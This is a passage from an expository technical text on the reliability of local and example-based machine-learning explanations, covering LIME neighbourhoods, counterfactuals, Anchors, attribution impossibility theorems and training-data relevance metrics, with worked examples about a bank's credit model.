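With a width of 5, the score of 600 has almost no weight, so the fitted line is flat and the credit score seems not to matter. With a width of 20, the slope is

$$\frac{0.37 \times 20}{2 \times 0.78 \times 100 + 2 \times 0.37 \times 400} \approx 0.016,$$

so each extra point seems to raise the chance of repayment by 1.6 percentage points. Neither line reveals that the prediction changes abruptly at 607.5.

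LIME's Python software puts the features on a common scale, then sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With 16 features, the width is 3. The R version omits the 0.75, so its width is 4. Under the formula above, an artificial instance at a distance of 3 has a weight of 0.37 in Python and 0.57 in R. Molnar finds no good explanation for the 0.75. He plots one model's predictions against a single feature and fits LIME at x = 1.6 with three different widths. The fitted lines differ so much that he asks whether the true effect there is negative, positive or zero. He calls the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem for tabular data and considers it unsolved.

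In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on data in which the outcome rises and falls with one feature, roughly like a sine wave. For one instance, a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve at that point. A width of 2 gave an average slope of 0.64, which has the opposite sign.

The quality of the fit can't settle the choice of width, because a tiny neighbourhood is easy to fit. Kopper therefore also looked at stability. In another simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and no effect beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct slope. At larger widths, LIME's estimate approached the average slope for the whole dataset, and at smaller widths it varied widely across 100 repetitions. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that gives stable results. The rule is sensible, but the range of good widths narrowed as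 the data became more complicated, and he could identify that range only because he had created the data and knew the correct slopes.

Other methods take the neighbourhood from the model. MAPLE, for example, uses the leaves of a random forest. Baehrens and colleagues approximated their iris classifier with a smooth function and chose the width that best reproduced its predictions, which was 0.26. This width is measured rather than arbitrary, but it is the same for every flower.

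LIME's explanations can be unstable even when the kernel width is fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but Molnar reports that repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation. He also cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which two very close instances got very different explanations.

### Why neighbourhoods empty out

The problem gets worse with more features because the neighbourhood contains less of the data. Halving the sides of a unit square leaves 25% of its area, but halving the sides of a 20-dimensional unit cube leaves $0.5^{20}$ of its volume, or about one millionth.

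Suppose the bank has a million past borrowers, spread evenly over 20 features. A neighbourhood that spans half the range of each feature would contain about one borrower. To capture 1% of them, it would have to span about 79% of each range, since $0.79^{20} \approx 0.01$, and would then include people who differ greatly from the applicant. Poché and colleagues warn that when data is sparse, the retrieved instances may be so far away that their relevance is questionable.

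Real data is less sparse than this calculation suggests because features tend to vary together. People with high incomes usually have higher rents and larger savings, so three columns may contain little more information than one. Likewise, photographs are only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values.

LIME fills an empty neighbourhood with artificial instances, but Molnar notes that its tabular version draws each feature separately and ignores correlations between features. It might create a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the explanation would then partly describe how the model treats people who couldn't exist.

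This version also draws its samples around the centre of the dataset instead of around the instance, so only the weights can make the explanation local, and with many features they hardly do. For an average applicant described by 100 independent features, the default width is 7.5, and about two thirds of the samples have weights between 0.13 and 0.22. Most samples therefore count about equally, and the fitted formula describes the model as a whole more than its behaviour near the applicant.

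### Finding where the pattern ends

Another approach is to look for the edge of the neighbourhood. A counterfactual is the closest instance that the model treats differently, and a semi-factual is the farthest one that it treats the same. With $h$ as the model and $d$ as the distance, Poché and colleagues define them as

$$\text{CF}(x) = \arg\min_{x'\,:\,h(x') \neq h(x)} d(x, x'), \qquad \text{SF}(x) = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,h(x') = h(x)} d(x, x').$$

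In the survey, the counterfactual and the semi-factual must both come from the training data. For the applicant with 620, the counterfactual is borrower C, who has 600 and who the model predicts will default. The semi-factual is borrower E, who has 645 and who the model predicts will repay.

Neither shows her exactly where the pattern ends. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, observe that a nearest counterfactual implies every closer instance gets the original prediction. This holds if the search covers all possible instances, but the bank searched only five borrowers. The applicant would conclude that her prediction stays the same down to 600, but it changes at 607.5.

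The semi-factual has a different problem. Borrower E is farther from the boundary than the applicant, so she learns only that a better score would also have been good enough. The formula rewards distance in any direction, but it would be more informative to tell her, "Even with a score of 608, the model would have predicted repayment." A distant semi-factual also doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same everywhere in between. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note that researchers have no agreed definition of a semi-factual. Some require that the change not move the instance away from the boundary. Others use the minimum sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied for k-NN.

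A search of all possible instances can get closer to the boundary. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, describe an algorithm called Growing Spheres, which needs only the ability to query the model:

1. Generate random instances in a small ball around the original. If any of them gets a different prediction, halve the radius and try again until none does.
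2. Search a series of shells, each farther out than the last, until an instance gets a different prediction.
3. Take the closest such instance and restore its features to their original values, starting with the smallest change. Stop before the prediction changes back.

Laugel and colleagues applied it to a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether people would share a news article widely. The forest predicted "not popular" for one article, and changing two features was enough to reverse that prediction. The features were the share count of the least-shared article it referred to, which had to rise by 2,016, and a measure of how widely people shared articles with the same keywords.

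However, a random search can miss a closer counterfactual, particularly with many features. Artelt and colleagues review existing proofs about finding the closest one. This problem is hard for most single models and for combinations of models, in the sense used earlier for k-NN. Exceptions include decision trees and models whose output only ever rises or only ever falls with each feature. Artelt and colleagues also prove that in some settings it is hard to compute even an approximate answer, such as a counterfactual guaranteed to be at most twice as far away as the closest one.

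These results concern the worst case. Practical methods often find useful counterfactuals, but they rarely guarantee that no closer one exists. A counterfactual at a distance of 5 proves that the pattern ends within that distance, but it may end closer to the original instance.

### Rules with a stated range

Anchors, the 2018 follow-up to LIME, explains a prediction with a rule such as "credit score above 615". A rule's precision is the share of instances meeting it that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all instances that meet it. In the bank's model, "above 615" and "above 607.5" both have a precision of 100%, but the second has more coverage. A rule of "above 590" would cover still more people but be less precise. People can check whether such a rule applies to them, but they can't do this with LIME's coefficients unless someone specifies which instances the coefficients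 apply to.

Dasgupta and co-workers generalise this into two tests. Consistency asks whether instances with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency asks whether an explanation that is true of another instance comes with the same prediction there, even if that instance has a different explanation of its own. Suppose a program labels a landscape "savannah" because it contains a zebra. The explanation is consistent if all the pictures explained by a zebra get the label "savannah". It is sufficient if all the pictures that contain a zebra get that label, including one that the program explains by a baobab tree. With $e(x)$ as the explanation of instance $x$, the two measures are

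$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big], \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big],$$

where $x'$ is a random instance from the population in which people will use the model. For a rule from Anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

Dasgupta and colleagues worked through a case in which a model predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. One test record described a 38-year-old farm or fishery worker who had finished high school, and the model predicted that he earned less. They ran Anchors twice, once with a low precision requirement and once with a high one.

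| | Low requirement | High requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Test records with the same explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test records that meet the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Both rules apply to many people besides this man. The stricter rule raises sufficiency by three percentage points but applies to fewer than a quarter as many people. One of its conditions concerns the record's survey weight, the number of people the record represents in the census. A rule can therefore predict the model's behaviour well without giving the man any reason he would recognise.

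The same tests work for neighbours. Suppose the bank explains each prediction by showing the closest borrower. Borrower C is the closest for every applicant between 595 and 615, but the model predicts default for those below 607.5 and repayment for those above. If applicants are spread evenly, someone with 612 shares her prediction with only 37.5% of the people who get the same explanation. Borrower D is the closest for applicants between 615 and 637.5, and the model predicts repayment for all of them, so his consistency is 100%. The bank could calculate consistency for every borrower and stop using those with low consistency as explanations.

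Sufficiency is harder to define for neighbours, because it isn't obvious when borrower D "applies" to someone. He could apply to everyone who is closer to him than to any other borrower, but an applicant can't check that without seeing the other borrowers. He could instead apply to everyone within, say, 10 points of him, but then the explanation becomes a rule. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of how well treatments work, uses both measures but reports sufficiency only for rules.

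A high score on these tests doesn't make an explanation informative. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. Two instances with identical scores must therefore have identical predictions. An explanation that highlights every word of a text is also perfectly consistent, but trivially so.

An explanation that no other instance shares is also impossible to test. In an experiment on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues evaluated a method that explains each prediction by highlighting every word. Its true consistency was 1, but their estimate was 0 because no two reviews had the same explanation. They prove that no estimation method can solve this problem. If every explanation is different, a system with a consistency of 1 and a system with a consistency of 0.5 can look identical on any finite sample.

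When explanations do repeat, the amount of data needed grows with the number of distinct explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records, although the true value was again 1. The results also depend on the population. When the researchers divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group and SHAP was in the other. A bank that moves into a new market would need to repeat the tests there.

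### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants can't run the bank's model themselves, and the bank has a motive to make its explanations look good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether a group of applicants could detect bad explanations by pooling the predictions and explanations they have received. They treat a local explanation as a region around an instance and a simple rule for predictions inside it. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the people in the region. The group wants to estimate what share of the explanations are bad.

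They can do so only if other members fall inside the regions. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, which is what the half-width cube holds in 20 dimensions, a group needs about a million members before it can expect one of them to fall there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method of checking there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. With an error tolerance of $\epsilon$, the method has at least a one-in-three chance of giving a wrong estimate if the number of members is below

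$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with roughly $1/\epsilon^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ members, ignoring logarithmic factors. For small tolerances, both numbers grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so regions a tenth as large need about ten times as many people.

The lower bound assumes continuous data, a tolerance below 1/48, $\gamma$ below 1/3 and a $\lambda$ smaller than the tolerance squared. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions in practice are often so small that checking is impossible. In their constructed example, the data lies on three nested spheres, and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear rule. For a point on the outer sphere, any such explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth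 of the data in its ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than one in a billion. They also argue from published examples that explanations of real photographs are just as local, but they did not measure this.

The result is a strong objection to letting a company vouch for its own explanations, but a weaker one to local explanations in general, because it applies only to people who can't choose the model's inputs. A regulator with access could generate as many instances as it needed inside any region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving auditors more access for this reason. Rules with wide coverage also avoid the problem. The stricter census rule, for example, applied to 1,690 test records, which is enough to check it.

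### When the scores fit opposite models

A different limit applies even to someone who has the correct explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. They consider scores with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a baseline, which is a set of reference instances.
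- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along the path from a baseline to the instance.

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from income alone and uses an applicant who earns 20 thousand as the baseline. The model gives him a 50% chance of repaying and gives a new applicant, who earns 40 thousand, a 70% chance. Completeness requires her income to have a score of +20 percentage points. That score would be the same whether the model gave someone who earns 45 thousand a higher or a lower chance than hers, so she can't infer from it that earning more would help.

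Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any instance and any two kinds of local behaviour, such as a prediction that rises with a feature and one that falls. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which behaviour a model has. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising the falling kind and specificity the probability of recognising the rising kind, each for the least favourable model. Then

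$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes feature values outside the range in question, as it usually does, and that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in either way near the instance and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. An applicant who knew that the bank's predictions always rise with income could draw conclusions that the theorem otherwise rules out. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure for much simpler functions, but also proves that scoring groups of features together can succeed where scoring single features fails.

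Since a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature's score predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on the images.

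The theorem matters for methods that use such scores to choose or explain neighbours, though it isn't about neighbours itself. The apple-quality example used SHAP to highlight shared features, and COLE can compare instances by any set of contribution scores. If the scores are complete and linear, two instances may have matching scores even though the model would respond in opposite ways to the same small change in each.

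Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on an exact question and putting it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can change it at random $n$ times and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the feature can change by up to $\delta$ and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of that size is at least

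$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features at once, the researchers need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Many practical questions need far fewer. If the applicant with a score of 620 wants to know whether losing 20 points would change her prediction, the bank can run its model once at 600 and tell her that it would.

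## Which measures of similarity reflect the model

A bank that wants to show an applicant past borrowers has to choose a relevance metric, and different metrics can give different results even for a model simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a model takes two features and gives class 1 a probability of $\sigma(2x_1)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability. The model ignores $x_2$. The weights are assumed for this example rather than learned from the instances below. For the test instance (1, 1), the probability of class 1 is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the model predicts class 1.

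| Training instance | Label | Probability of class 1 | Squared input distance | Difference in model's score | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−0.1, 1) | 0 | 0.450 | 1.21 | 2.2 | −0.048 | −0.63 |
| B (1, 3) | 1 | 0.881 | 4 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.89 |
| C (−3, 6) | 1 | 0.002 | 41 | 8 | 0.357 | 0.32 |

For this model, the loss gradient is the error times the input, $(p - y)x$. With the predicted class as its label, the test instance has an error of $0.8808 - 1 = -0.1192$. B has the same error, so the dot product of their gradients is $0.1192^2 \times (1 \times 1 + 1 \times 3) = 0.057$. C has an error of −0.9975, so the dot product of its gradient with the test instance's is $0.1192 \times 0.9975 \times (-3 + 6) = 0.357$. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosines.

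Input distance ranks A first, although the model puts A in the other class. The dot product ranks C first, although the model gives C's recorded label a probability of 0.2%. The model's score and the gradient cosine both rank B first.

Even these two metrics can disagree. An instance at (1, −3) with label 1 would get the same prediction as B, but its gradient cosine would be −0.45. The gradient has an entry for the weight on $x_2$, which is zero now but could change with more training. Gradient similarity therefore depends partly on what the model could still learn.

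### Three minimum requirements

Nobody can read off the right neighbour for a real network in this way. Hanawa and colleagues instead used three tests that they think any reasonable metric should pass:

- The model randomisation test ranks all the training instances by relevance, first for the trained model and then for a copy with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the metric probably ignores the model.
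- The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training instance has the label that the model predicted for the test instance.
- The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains a model on those. It then checks whether the top-ranked instance comes from the same original class as the test instance. For example, if cats and frogs are both in class A, a cat's nearest neighbour should be a cat.

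The randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and the other two concern plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on six datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, questions, news articles and two sets of tabular data. They used logistic regression and neural networks, in 13 combinations of model and dataset. They repeated each test ten times, each time with a newly trained model and 500 test instances.

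| Metric | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last-layer cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All-layer cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Last-layer dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
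| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The scores are average success rates. The Fisher kernel resembles an influence function but replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine because only this metric did well on all three tests.

Gradient cosine's lead on the subclass test is smaller than it looks. Its average includes six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so don't count towards the averages for hidden-layer metrics. On the seven neural networks alone, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 and all-layer cosine about 0.74, with all-layer cosine doing better on four of the seven.

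The evidence against all-layer cosine therefore comes from the randomisation test. Its rankings for the trained and random networks had a correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) of almost 0.8 on the digits and on one of the tabular datasets. But the threshold for passing was lenient, since last-layer cosine passed with a correlation of 0.60 on that tabular dataset.

It's also unclear whether a random network's explanations are worthless. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) ranked 500 training instances with four methods, using both a trained and an untrained network. The researchers then removed the top-ranked instances for each of 100 test instances, retrained the network, and checked whether its prediction became wrong. Even the untrained network's rankings did better than random removal. A metric whose ranking hardly depends on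 the parameters may therefore still find instances that matter to the prediction.

### Why long gradients mislead

Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product all have the form $\phi(z) \cdot \phi(z')$, where $\phi$ turns an instance into a list of numbers. The gradient dot product uses the loss gradient as $\phi(z)$, and influence functions multiply that gradient by $H^{-1/2}$.

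A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the lists. Let $z_i$ be a good neighbour and $z_j$ a bad one. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the bad neighbour always ranks higher if

$$\lVert \phi(z_i) \rVert < \lVert \phi(z_j) \rVert \cos\big(\phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z_j)\big).$$

In the worked example, B's gradient has a length of 0.38. C's gradient has a length of 6.69 and a cosine of 0.32 with the test instance's gradient, for a product of about 2.1. C would rank first even if B's gradient pointed in the same direction as the test instance's.

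Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that classified colour photographs. Very few training images had extremely long gradients, but these three metrics selected only those images, often regardless of their class. RelatIF addresses the same outlier problem.

Replacing the dot product with a cosine removes the effect of vector length. For the Fisher kernel, this raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.96 on the class test and from 0.18 to 0.71 on the subclass test. The same change turns an influence function into the version of RelatIF in the table, which scored 0.78 on the class test, compared with 0.37 for the influence function. The change doesn't always work. On the colour photographs, RelatIF scored only 0.12 with the small network, and choosing at random among ten classes would score about 0.10.

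### What the labels contribute

Gradient cosine has an advantage over the hidden-layer metrics in the class test because a training instance's gradient depends on its label, while its representation doesn't. Hanawa and colleagues show how this works for logistic regression.

Let $p$ be the list of class probabilities that the model gives an instance, and let $r$ be its error, which is $p$ with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. Each class $c$ has its own weights $w_c$, and the gradient of the loss for those weights is $r_c\,x$. Adding up the products over all the classes gives

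$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z') = \sum_c r_c\, r'_c\, (x \cdot x') = (r \cdot r')(x \cdot x').$$

The length of each full gradient is $\lVert r \rVert \lVert x \rVert$, so dividing by both lengths gives

$$\cos\big(\nabla L(z), \nabla L(z')\big) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

The entry of $r$ for the label is never positive, and the other entries are never negative. If two instances have the same label, every product $r_c r'_c$ is therefore zero or more, and so is $\cos(r, r')$. If their labels differ, the cosine can be negative.

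Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. It predicts "cat", so the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The training set contains an identical photograph labeled "dog", whose error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The cosine of the two errors is −0.90. Because the photographs are identical, $\cos(x, x') = 1$, so the gradient cosine is also −0.90. This metric therefore ranks an exact copy of the photograph near the bottom because its label differs from the prediction.

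Ranking by gradient cosine would hide useful evidence. Dodge found defendants whose exact matches in the training data mostly had the opposite outcome to the one the model predicted. Gradient cosine would rank the matches with the opposite outcome last, so the defendant would see only people who had the predicted outcome.

The colour photographs show how misleading this could be. Logistic regression classified only 35% of them correctly, yet the ten images ranked highest by gradient cosine all had the predicted label in nearly every case. A user would see ten trucks supporting the prediction "truck" from a model that is wrong about two thirds of the time. With plain input distance, the nearest image had the predicted label only 24% of the time, which would give the user a better idea of how unreliable the model is.

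Hanawa and colleagues defend the class test by arguing that an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like an error. They cite research in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and they worry that users would reject accurate predictions. This concern is reasonable if the model is good, but someone trying to find out whether it is good needs to see when it treats an image of a dog as similar to an image of a cat.

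With only two classes, the two errors point in either the same direction or opposite directions, so $\cos(r, r')$ is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. The model's weights affect gradient cosine only through the predicted label. If the weights in the worked example were (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), the model would use $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. It would still predict class 1 for the test instance, and A would now have the same score as the test instance. But the gradient cosines would stay at −0.63, 0.89 and 0.32, and B would still rank first.

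The randomisation test might not detect this. The correlation is 1 if a random model predicts the same class and −1 if it predicts the other class, because the ranking reverses. The average over many test instances could therefore be close to zero, which is the ideal result. All the datasets in this test had at least four classes, so the extreme case didn't arise.

Neural networks are less vulnerable. For the last layer's weights, the same derivation gives $\cos(r, r')\cos(h, h')$, where $h$ is the representation, which depends on the trained network. On the colour photographs, the error term alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so gradient cosine must also depend on other information.

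A faithful metric may fail the subclass test. If a network has learned only that cats and frogs belong to class A, the metric may well return a frog for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this by plotting the networks' representations. The digits and questions formed fairly clear groups by original class, but the photographs and news formed vague ones. Gradient cosine scored 0.97 for the digits and 0.43 for the photographs with the small network, and part of this gap may reflect what the networks learned.

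### Tests with a known or measured cause

Other researchers test metrics against actual retraining. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, includes two such measures. Leave-one-out correlation compares the predicted effect of deleting each instance with the actual effect. For the linear datamodeling score, which uses larger changes, researchers train models on various subsets of the data, add up the scores of the instances in each subset, and check whether the totals predict the models' outputs. These tests address the training claim directly, but they require many retrainings.

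Simple metrics can do well on such tests. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) compared gradient methods with plain similarity search on text classifiers, using leave-one-out retraining and the randomisation test. Similarity search was fairly competitive and also helped reveal misleading patterns in a dataset.

A stricter approach is to plant the cause of a prediction. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) put the same artificial mark on some training images from one class. After training, they add the mark to test images from the other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. The mark is the likely reason for these errors, so a faithful metric should rank a marked training image first.

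Random choice would pass about 3% of the time. A metric that only matched the predicted label would pass about 30% of the time, because the marked images make up roughly that share of their class. Matching labels is therefore not enough for this test, although it is enough for the identical class test.

Yolcu and colleagues also measure how quickly a metric finds training images with deliberately wrong labels. Metrics that rank outliers first have an advantage in this test, so a high score doesn't mean that a metric explains individual predictions well.

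The class test is even less informative about faithfulness when researchers extend it to language models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) counts a retrieved text as correct if it shares a category with the test text, such as task, source or whether it is safe. On the safety data, both the paper's own method and a gradient method called LoGra did worse than GTE-Small, a general-purpose text-comparison model that uses no information about the model being explained.

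### Keeping the relevant outliers

Ignoring the length of gradients can discard outliers that matter. If a test instance is unusual, the most helpful neighbour may be an equally unusual training instance. Nematov and colleagues designed AIDE to keep such instances while avoiding training instances that appear in every explanation.

AIDE first estimates each training instance's influence and divides the instances into four groups, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. It keeps only instances with extreme influence, then chooses a set $E$ of $k$ instances from each group by looking for the highest value of

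$$\sum_{z \in E}\big(0.2\,|I(z)| + 0.8\,P(z)\big) + 0.5\,D(E).$$

Here $I$ is influence, $P$ is the instance's similarity to the test instance inside the model, and $D$ is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen instances. Nematov and co-workers used these weights in their experiments.

Suppose influence runs from 0 to 1. An outlier with an influence of 1 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.28. An ordinary instance with an influence of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.80, so AIDE chooses it first. A near-copy of that instance scores 0.79, but its similarity to the first choice is 0.98, so choosing it second would give a total of $0.80 + 0.79 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 1.60$. Another instance scores only 0.60, but its similarity to the first choice is 0.5, which gives a total of 1.65. AIDE chooses this instance second because the near-copy would add little to the first choice.

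The groups also address the concern about hiding the model's confusion. For a prediction that seems correct, AIDE shows supporting instances, some with the predicted label and some with a different one. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows instances that support and oppose it. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups. In one example, a network mistook a fish for a dog. People appeared in all the supporting dog pictures and in the opposing fish pictures, but not in the fish pictures that supported the prediction by contrast. This suggested that the network associated people with dogs, and the researchers then found other pictures of fish with people that it had misclassified.

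Nematov and co-workers tested AIDE by planting rules in a spam filter's training data. One rule was that French messages are spam. They added 110 French messages, labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate, and confirmed that the filter had mostly learned the rule. When they explained predictions for new French messages, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 93% for influence functions and 59% for RelatIF. French messages that broke the rule made up 90% of AIDE's opposing examples, 91% of those from influence functions and 25% of those from RelatIF. AIDE had a larger lead over influence functions on a rule about short messages with question marks, where 88% of its supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 52% for influence functions.

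RelatIF did badly because the planted messages had high losses, so its correction for outliers removed the evidence it was supposed to find. This is a reason not to assume that a metric which ignores gradient length is always more faithful. However, the test may favour AIDE. French messages resemble each other, so a plain search for similar texts might also have found them, but the researchers compared AIDE only with methods that estimate influence.

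### Choosing a few documents for a language model

Language models produce text rather than choosing from a short list of classes, so the identical class test often doesn't apply. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes a test that needs no labels or retraining. It measures how well the loss gradients of a few selected documents can reproduce the gradient of the text being explained.

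If $G$ is the gradient of that text and $A$ contains the gradients of the selected documents, the reconstruction is a weighted combination $At$. The weights $t$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is

$$10\log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert G - At \rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. The unit is the decibel. A score of 0 is what a reconstruction of all zeros would get, and every 10 decibels above that means a squared error ten times smaller.

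Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on a large collection of instructions and responses. They explained 1,000 texts by selecting from 86,600 training documents. They ranked the documents with DataInf (which approximates influence functions), LESS (which compares gradients) and BM25 (which measures word overlap). The table gives average scores in decibels for selections of ten documents.

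| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest absolute scores | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| AIDE, adapted for text generation | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| Best coverage-based selection of high-ranked documents | −18.23 | −18.42 | 30.00 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Lowest absolute scores | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

For the two gradient-based methods, the standard practice of showing the most influential documents did far worse than random choice. So did choosing the most helpful or the most harmful ones. The coverage-based strategy is the researchers' own remedy for redundancy. It takes the 100 highest-ranked documents and looks for a small set $S$ that represents them well, by maximising

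$$F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}_{ij}.$$

Each of the 100 documents contributes its similarity to the closest selected one, so a second near-copy adds almost nothing. The strategy can also give extra weight to influence. It did better than selecting the highest-ranked documents for all three methods, but with DataInf and LESS it still did much worse than selecting at random.

The *least* influential documents probably do surprisingly well because their gradients are small. Suppose the gradient to reconstruct is (1, 0) and the selection contains a single document, whose weight must then be 1. A document with gradient (10, 10) points roughly in the right direction, but its squared error is $9^2 + 10^2 = 181$, for a score of −22.6. A document with gradient (0, 0.1) is irrelevant, but its squared error is only 1.01, for a score of −0.04. The scores near zero in the table may therefore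 come from documents with tiny gradients rather than relevant ones. A score of −22.87 requires a combination of gradients roughly 13 times as long as the one to reconstruct, so long gradients seem to lower the scores here too. Schoenegger and Roth found similar rankings in preliminary runs with other restrictions on the weights, so the rule that weights add up to 1 may not fully explain the results.

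They also checked the score by fine-tuning each model for one more step on the selected documents and measuring whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The score had almost no correlation with this effect across all selections (0.09), but the correlation was 0.58 among selections that scored above zero. This result depends on BM25, for which the correlation was about 0.5 in each of the three models. For DataInf and LESS, it was negative in all three, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42. The score is therefore better supported as a test of documents chosen by word overlap than of documents chosen by influence.

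BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would fail the randomisation test, yet its selections reproduced the model's gradients best. Documents that share many words evidently tend to have similar gradients. A metric can therefore find instances that the model treats alike without depending on the model, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for a particular prediction.

The choice of metric still matters for language models. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods across seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal states, separate text-comparison models or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task, but was consistent across models.

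They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, using 2,000 random pairs for each text. They suggest that earlier studies found similar performance across methods because the methods agree on such comparisons, even though their full rankings differ. An explanation shows only the top few documents, so a developer who switches from word overlap to gradients may show the user quite different evidence for the same answer.

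## Whether similar instances help people judge a prediction

A relevance metric can find instances that a model really does treat alike, and the explanation may still help nobody. Suppose a loan officer at the bank has to decide whether to follow the model's prediction for an applicant, and the bank shows her three past borrowers. They could affect her in four ways:

- Liking: she finds the explanation clear, sufficient or convincing.
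- Trust: she thinks better of the model as a whole.
- Prediction: she can say what the model would predict for another applicant.
- Error detection: she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

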